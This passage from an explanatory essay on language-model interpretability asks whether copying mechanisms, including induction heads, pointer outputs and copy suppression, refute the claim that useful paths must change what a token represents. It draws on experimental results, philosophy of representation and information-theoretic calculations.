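They also invented a very simple copying task, SpamLang, in which each sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated. The next token is always the same as the one just read, so there is nothing to search for. They prove that a stream of two numbers is enough to represent the solution for any number of symbols. But the task became harder for the models to learn as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest vocabulary the models failed at every learning rate tried. The later paper extends the task to about 512,000 symbols, where an ordinary model with a stream of 576 numbers reached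 34% accuracy. Models with a pointer solved the task at every vocabulary size.

Whether the embeddings were tied made little difference to these failures. A tied model can copy without changing the token's code, so the difficulty can't lie only in translating from an input code to an output code. A model that copies through the unembedding also has to learn to make one vector pick out one token from the whole vocabulary, even when it could leave the vector as it was. (This is an inference from the tied results.)

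### Doubts about the explanation

A pointer clearly makes copying easier to learn. It is less clear that the lost error signal is the reason. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, had raised several objections before the pointer models came out. (The LM head is another name for the unembedding.)

One objection is that restricting the output matrix not only compresses the error signal but also directly worsens the model's predictions. Murugan separated these effects in a model with 2.26 million parameters and a stream of 96 numbers. Halving the dimensions of the signal sent back, with predictions calculated as usual, raised the loss by 0.06, compared with 0.18 for halving the dimensions of the output matrix itself. So in this small model, most of the harm did not come from compressing the signal.

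Murugan also points out that the part of the signal that doesn't reach the stream still trains the output matrix. In an even smaller model, removing that part from the matrix's updates raised the loss from 2.26 to 2.89.

The objection to SpamLang is that the models may have seen too few separate sequences for each symbol. Godey and Artzi calculated that each symbol would occur about 300 times in training, even with their largest vocabulary. But a sequence repeats one symbol 64 times, so each symbol appears in only about five sequences. Murugan tested whether this matters on a related task, in which the model had to predict each symbol's fixed partner. The model got every answer right when it saw each symbol in 128 separate sequences of length one, but got 26.6% right when it saw each in two sequences of length 64, which is the same number of tokens.

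This test replaced copying with a list of arbitrary pairs, so it doesn't show that a model would need many examples of each symbol to learn to repeat them. But it does suggest another reason why pointers solve SpamLang. The unembedding has a separate row for every symbol, and training has to get each of them right. A pointer can use the same rule for all symbols. In fact, it hardly needs a rule, because every position in the sequence holds the same symbol and the pointer is right wherever it points. The model only has to learn to open the gate. Solving SpamLang is therefore weak evidence about the error signal. (This argument is an inference from the design of the task.)

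Removing the bottleneck is a better test. Godey and Artzi trained models on single bytes instead of tokens, which reduced the vocabulary to 257 options, fewer than the 576 numbers in the stream. An output matrix of this shape loses none of the error signal. The pointer no longer reduced the loss, which was 0.692 with it and 0.691 without. The model still used the pointer, since the effective gate averaged 0.11, slightly more than the 0.09 in the comparable model trained on tokens.

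The bottleneck account predicts this result. However, a small vocabulary also makes it easier for a vector to pick out one option, and it removes the limits on which probabilities the output can express. The result therefore links the pointer's benefit to the difficulty of a large output layer, but doesn't separate the effect of the error signal from the other difficulties. Whichever of these is responsible, ordinary copying is harder because it has to turn the token back into a choice from the whole vocabulary, and the pointer avoids that step.

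### When and where to copy

The pointer still has to find the right position, and it can only do so by what the final vector there contains. To copy "Tor" after a second "Vex", it needs the layers below to have recorded the first "Vex" at the position of "Tor", just as an induction head does. By the last layer, the same vector also has to predict what comes after "Tor". One vector thus serves as a prediction for the ordinary output and as an address for the pointer. (This, too, is an inference from the equations.)

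Godey and Artzi tested how much the pointer depends on these addresses by training the pointer's own two matrices as usual but blocking its error signal from reaching the rest of the model. In a model with 135 million parameters, this reduced the improvement in loss from 0.031 to 0.008 nats. The model also used the pointer less, with an average effective gate of 0.036 instead of 0.091.

They take this as evidence that the pointer helps mainly by giving the layers below a better training signal. The full pointer models also improved on tokens for which the copy gate was almost closed, which supports this explanation. But the drop could also have a simpler cause. With the signal blocked, the layers below never learn to write addresses for the pointer, so it has to use whatever they wrote for the ordinary output. This would make any pointer work less well, even in a model whose output matrix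 lost nothing.

Another experiment separates finding a token from carrying it. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models to answer questions from a set of documents, but encoded each document separately and hid it from the attention heads that read the question. Only the pointer could reach the documents. With five irrelevant documents in the set, the models kept 90% to 97% of the accuracy they had when the heads could see everything. In a control without a pointer, the model could reach the documents only through its last attention layer, which had to carry the answer as a vector. It did no better than a model that never saw the documents. (The comparison somewhat favours the pointer, which had practised copying throughout its original training.)

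The model encoded these documents without the question as input, so it had to select the answer at the position making the prediction, as GPT-2 does with Mary's name.

That position also has to determine when to copy, and the model still uses the unembedding for this. The copy gate is the probability of a token in the output vocabulary, so the final vector has to point towards that token's row before the pointer has any effect. The model therefore needs an output code for the decision to copy, even though it can copy "cat" without an output code for "cat".

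## Whether copying breaks the transition claim

A model with a pointer output can copy "cat" from the text to the prediction without giving it a new code, new content or even its own vector. Whether this refutes the transition claim depends on which kind of change the claim requires and how much of the model counts as the path. Very little published work addresses this question directly, so most of the answer is inferred from the mechanisms.

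### Copying as a counterexample

The transition claim covers every useful path, so one useful path without a transition would refute it. Copying seems to provide many such paths. The output token is the same as the input token, and in the three-token model even its vector points the same way throughout. That model is a toy, unlike the pointer models. In Godey and Artzi's models, only the pointer could supply a number from far back in the text, and a pointer never turns a token into anything else.

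In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call induction a non-content-specific computation, meaning that it applies the same procedure whatever the tokens are. The term comes from Shea's *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*. Shea contrasts this kind of computation with that of a basic neural network, which learns many separate input-output dispositions. The direct path's entry from "Barack" to "Obama" is one such disposition, and an induction circuit doesn't need it. Millière and Buckner compare the part of the stream that holds the previous token to a variable in a computer program. One head sets its value and a later head looks it up, whatever the value is.

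An induction circuit applies the same procedure whatever the content, but this doesn't prove that the content stays the same, since a cipher also applies one procedure to any text and changes it. The circuit does weaken Clancy's argument from the reuse of behaviours, because many unrelated situations lead to one procedure that, unlike Clancy's running neuron, doesn't represent any particular output.

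The best reply is that content is more than the identity of a token. Millière and Buckner list three conditions that mainstream theories set for a pattern of activity to represent something. It has to carry information about the thing, influence the model's behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the thing. A record of Zelmira is wrong if the text contained a different name, whereas a prediction of Zelmira is wrong if a different token comes next. Either could be right while the other is wrong, so they can't have quite the same content.

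This reply works, but only because it treats role as part of "content". Copying refutes a transition claim that requires a different token or a different code, but it doesn't yet refute one that requires only a different role.

### Whether a change of role is enough

There is some evidence that the difference between a record and a prediction is real inside a model, and not just a choice of words. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied Gemma-2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream down into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. Each feature has its own vector. Arad and colleagues applied the logit lens to that vector and noted the 20 tokens it most resembled. They then gave each feature two scores:

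- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also among those 20.
- The output score measures how probable the best-placed of those 20 becomes when the researchers amplify the feature.

One feature in layer 8 of the 2-billion-parameter model resembled "primary" and responded to that word. Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary". A feature in layer 22 resembled "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it made the model write about hair.

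Gemma-2 is a tied model, so the same matrix decodes both vectors as words. The evidence that one is a record and the other a prediction comes from the intervention, not from this decoding.

Arad and colleagues took 100 random features from every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. A few features scored high on both, but these tended to promote words that usually appear with a given word instead of the word itself. For example, amplifying a feature that resembled "contact" made the model write "lenses".

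That makes sense, because a feature that responded to "contact" and also promoted "contact" would predict an immediate repeat, which is seldom right. A model that stores a name at one position and predicts it at another has good reason to use different vectors for the two jobs. In trained models, then, a change of role may usually come with a change of code. (Arad and colleagues didn't test copying or follow one token along a path, so this is an inference.)

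In Millière and Buckner's account of the induction circuit, a token's role also depends on which part of the stream holds it. Their diagram shows the previous token in one part and the token to predict next in a separate part.

Relying on role makes the claim true too easily. Lys and colleagues expect a shift at some depth because of the one-token offset. The same offset guarantees a change of role on every path to the output, even one that passes through no layers, because the unembedding turns whatever reaches it into scores for the next token.

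A path turns a record of the input token into a prediction whether it makes the model's predictions better or worse. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer in which the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" leads to "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection can only make predictions worse.

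A change of role therefore isn't a sign that a path is useful, and we could have deduced that change from the training target without looking inside the network. For the claim to add anything testable, it would have to specify where the role changes, or that it changes only once. Copy suppression already makes "only once" doubtful, since head 10.7 uses a prediction as a query.

### Counting the search as part of the path

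A defender could also argue that the path includes more than the chain of matrices that carries the token. Clancy's definition supports this, because it counts everything that leads to a given set of signals in the network and everything that follows from them as part of the pathway, which can therefore branch. The components that determine where a head attends would then belong to the pathway too. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, where they describe attention as processing information between positions as well as moving it. They explain where a head attends in terms of interactions between features.

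The search also accounts for most of the computation in copying. GPT-2 Small converts John's name into a position before it outputs "Mary", and Llama-3-70B computes an order of mention before it retrieves "coffee". The represented content clearly changes during both searches.

But they aren't the routes that carry "Mary" and "coffee" to the output. If the pathway includes all the causes of a prediction, Clancy's guarantee only means that something among those causes changes. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't settle whether anything happens to the token.

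The search doesn't end in an output representation either. In the idealised induction circuit, it ends in a set of attention weights, which would be the same if Tor were replaced by another name. The pointers that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found come closest to an exception, because some of them already identify the answer. Apart from those pointers, the content changed during the search doesn't reach the output, which receives the token's content unchanged.

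### The information a copied token carries

Under Clancy's information criterion, a representation's information about the input and its information about the output should both peak at the divide. Copying is simple enough that we can check this by calculation.

Suppose a text has eight tokens, each drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 1,024. The model copies one of the eight to the output, and each is equally likely to be copied. Identifying one token among 1,024 takes 10 bits (2^10 = 1,024). A vector that identifies the first token therefore carries 10 bits about that token, and it still does if an attention head moves the vector unchanged to another position.

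To find out how much the first token reveals about the output, compare the uncertainty about the output with and without it. Without it, the uncertainty is 10 bits. With it, the output matches the first token with probability

1/8 + 7/8 × 1/1,024 = 0.126

The small second term covers the cases where the model copies another position that happens to hold the same token. Each of the other 1,023 tokens has a probability of 7/8 × 1/1,024 = 0.000854. The remaining uncertainty is

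0.126 × log₂(1/0.126) + 1,023 × 0.000854 × log₂(1/0.000854) = 0.38 + 8.91 = 9.29 bits

so the first token carries 10 − 9.29 = 0.71 bits about the output.

If we learn that the model will copy the first token, the output is certain to match it, so the first token carries 10 bits about the output. If we learn that the model will copy a different token, the first token carries none.

| | Information about the token itself | Information about the output |
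|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 10 bits | 0.71 bits |
| After the choice, for the copied token | 10 bits | 10 bits |

Clancy's criterion does not identify a divide here. Information about the token stays constant, while information about the output rises to 10 bits and stays there to the end. Clancy expects information about the output to fall because in many networks each late unit controls only part of a large output, such as one patch of a picture. But a language model's output at one position is a single token, which one vector can specify completely.

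One would expect the constant 10 bits if copying is a counterexample to the transition claim. But the jump from 0.71 to 10 bits shows that how closely the output depends on the token does change. A defender of the claim might call that jump the transition.

The jump can occur without a change in the token's vector, though. It comes from selecting which token to copy, and it is larger when there are more candidates. With 64 candidates, each would start with 0.05 bits of information about the output. With two, each would start with 4 bits. With one, the token would carry all 10 bits from the start, so there would be no jump, although the model would still be copying.

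This supports the view that the real computation is in the search, but it also shows why we can't just move the transition there. Choosing one of eight positions takes 3 bits, but knowing only which position was chosen gives no information about the output token, because each position is equally likely to hold any token. Knowing the eight tokens but not the choice gives about 7 bits about the output, and it takes both to get all 10 bits. The change in information comes from combining the two, so neither the search nor the carried token has a transition of its own.

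Carrying information is also weak evidence of representation, since it meets only the first of the three conditions that Millière and Buckner list. In their example, someone throws block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone else might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Similarly, the 0.71 bits don't make the vector at the first position a weak prediction of the output, since they may only reflect how often the model copies that position.

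### Exempting copying from the claim

One could also defend the claim by saying that it never applied to copying. Clancy makes an exception for outputs that represent the input (y = x*), and copying looks like the extreme case of this, since its output is the input. A copying head could also count as one of Clancy's helpers.

The first exemption gives an odd result for copying. Clancy's rule for sections of a network puts the full network's divide after a section whose output represents its input, and before a section whose input represents its output. If a section copies a token perfectly, its input and output represent each other, so the rule puts the divide both before and after the section.

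The helper exemption is insufficient because, even if a copying head is only a helper, the path through it still connects the input to the output and affects the prediction. That path should therefore have a divide somewhere else. In a one-layer model without MLPs, the only other places are the embedding and the unembedding. Putting the divide at the unembedding repeats the argument from role.

More seriously, these exemptions can make the claim impossible to refute. If we exempt each path on which the output token matches the input token, only paths that change the token remain, and the claim that they change something is true by definition. We could avoid this by exempting only whole networks, chosen in advance. But a language model often has to predict tokens that aren't in the text, so as a whole it isn't a case of y = x*, and the claim would still have to hold for its copying paths.

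A theory of useful paths that exempts copying would leave out a good part of what language models do. Nearly a third of the tokens in Şahin and colleagues' training text completed a pair that had already occurred in the same context, though a model can predict many of these without copying because the pairs are common in text generally.

If a change of role counts as a transition, there is no need to exempt copying from the transition claim, because a copied token changes role like any other. The exemption matters only if a transition requires a change of code or content, and then it excludes exactly the cases that would disprove the claim.

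### Representations that describe and direct at once

The arguments so far assume that a vector represents either the input or the output at any given point. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between describing and directing. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) explains it with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. The list can be an inventory, which describes what is in the bag, or a shopping list, which directs what to put in it. If the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in the list in the first case and in the bag in the second.

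Millikan argues that some representations describe and direct at once. When a hen finds food, it calls its chicks. The call describes, because it works properly only if there is food, and it directs, because its function is to make the chicks come. The call leads straight to the action. The chicks presumably don't first form a belief about food, combine it with a desire to eat and draw a conclusion. Millikan therefore considers such a representation simpler than a pure description or a pure direction, rather than a combination of the two.

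The direct path from "Barack" to "Obama" resembles Millikan's example of the hen's call. One vector records that "Barack" occurred and makes "Obama" likely, with no steps in between, and what it records differs from what it makes likely. Copying is closer to Millikan's example of human intentions. Someone who has decided to do something can use the same representation to guide the action and to plan around it, so the representation describes and directs the same thing. Similarly, a single vector in a tied one-layer model can both record "Zelmira" and promote it.

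If that is the right way to see such a vector, the token would have both roles, input and output, from the start. There would be no point on the path where the vector changes from representing the input to representing the output, and no need for one, so the transition claim would be wrong about copying for a new reason.

This fits simple copying heads better than it fits flexible retrieval. Millikan regards the ability to store information with no immediate use as a mark of purely descriptive representation. The stream at "Mary", which can't reflect how the sentence goes on, looks like stored information that a later head may or may not use. The copy at the last position is much closer to a direction. (Millikan doesn't discuss language models, so these comparisons are inferences.)

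Even at the output, a vector can either describe or direct, depending on what happens next. When a model processes existing text, a mismatch between its prediction and the next token is an error in the prediction, just as a mismatch between an inventory and the stock is an error in the inventory. When the model generates text, the token it selects becomes the next token, much as an item on a shopping list ends up in the bag. The weights and the vector could be the same in both cases.

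Artiga objects to Millikan's category in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. Teleosemantics is the family of theories, including Millikan's, that explains what a representation means by its function. Artiga argues that if simple representations both describe and direct, the core of teleosemantics implies that all representations do. The label would then not help distinguish an early stage of a path from a late one. Relying on a change of role has much the same weakness, because every path that reaches the unembedding includes such a change.

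*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) supports a more modest point that holds despite the objection. It compares descriptions of features by what activates them with descriptions by their effect on the output. The effect-based descriptions were often more abstract versions of the activation-based ones, and in some cases the two combined gave a meaning that neither had alone. Clancy's test keeps only the simpler description, so for a feature like that it would discard half of what the feature does, even if there is nothing philosophically special about the feature.

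### Judging one path at a time

The transition claim also assumes that we can say what a single path represents and whether it is useful. Turner, Wu and Batson's one-layer model, which has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, shows how difficult this can be. It correctly completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The logit of "E" is the sum of contributions from the direct path, the attention heads and the MLP.

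None of the three ranks "E" first. The direct path favours "Mrs", attention favours "ely", and the MLP favours "ATION". But "E" is the one continuation that all three score fairly high. With invented numbers, the sum could look like this:

| | "Mrs" | "ely" | "ATION" | "E" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Attention | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| MLP | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

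If these were the only options, "E" would have a probability of about 95%.

The same thing could happen with a copied token, though this example doesn't involve copying. Several heads might attend to Zelmira and each favour a different, similar name, while all raising the score for Zelmira somewhat. The model would then copy the name exactly, but testing each path on its own would indicate that every path had changed the content.

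Usefulness has the same problem. Turner and colleagues call a connection helpful if removing it would raise the average loss. For a head that copies, let a be its attention to the token, w the token's entry on the diagonal of M, and p the probability the model ends up giving the token. Removing the connection changes the loss by

log(1 − p × (1 − e^(−aw))) + aw if the token comes next

log(1 − p × (1 − e^(−aw))) if it doesn't

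where the logarithms are natural. Suppose the head adds 2 to Zelmira's logit and the model gives her name a probability of 50%. Removing the connection raises the loss by 1.43 nats when Zelmira comes next and lowers it by 0.57 when something else does. The connection is therefore helpful if the name comes next in more than 28% of such cases. If other paths had already helped to bring the probability to 95%, the name would have to come next in more than 86% of cases.

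The head does the same thing in both situations, but whether it lies on a useful path depends on what the other paths contribute. We therefore can't tell from the path alone whether the transition claim applies to it. Most connections also matter little. Turner and colleagues found that removing the 70% of about 331 million connections with the least effect on the output made the model only about 0.01 nats worse.

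One way around this is to treat all the paths that contribute to a prediction as a unit. For a group of copying heads, the test would then correctly show that the token had stayed the same. But the claim would then be about something close to what Lys and colleagues measured, the state of a whole position at each layer, rather than about every useful path.

### Code, content and role in each mechanism

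The table shows which of the three kinds of change occur in each of the main mechanisms. Each row describes the route that carries the token unless it names another. Most entries are inferences from how the mechanisms work.

| Mechanism | Code | Content | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path from "Barack" to "Obama" | Vector stays the same | Different token | Record to prediction |
| Copying head in the tied toy model | Stays the same | Same token | Record to prediction |
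| Copying head in an untied model | Has to change if the input and output codes differ | Same token, with some boost to similar ones | Record to prediction |
| Head that completes " Ralph" with "alph" | Changes | Different token, same name | Record to prediction |
| Induction head, token it copies | As for other copying heads | Same token | Record to prediction, perhaps only after later layers have used it |
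| Induction head, token it matches | Changes, and can change back | Same token, until the match reduces it to a number | Record to address |
| Name mover in GPT-2 | Ends close to the token's embedding | Same token | Record to prediction |
| Lookback, pointer to the answer | Not known | Order of mention, not the word | Record of order to address |
| Concept heads in translation | Changes | Different token, same meaning | Record to material for later layers, then to prediction |
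| Copy suppression | Reverses in a tied model | Same token or a close variant | Record to evidence against the token |
| Pointer output | None, since no vector carries the token | Same token | Record to prediction |
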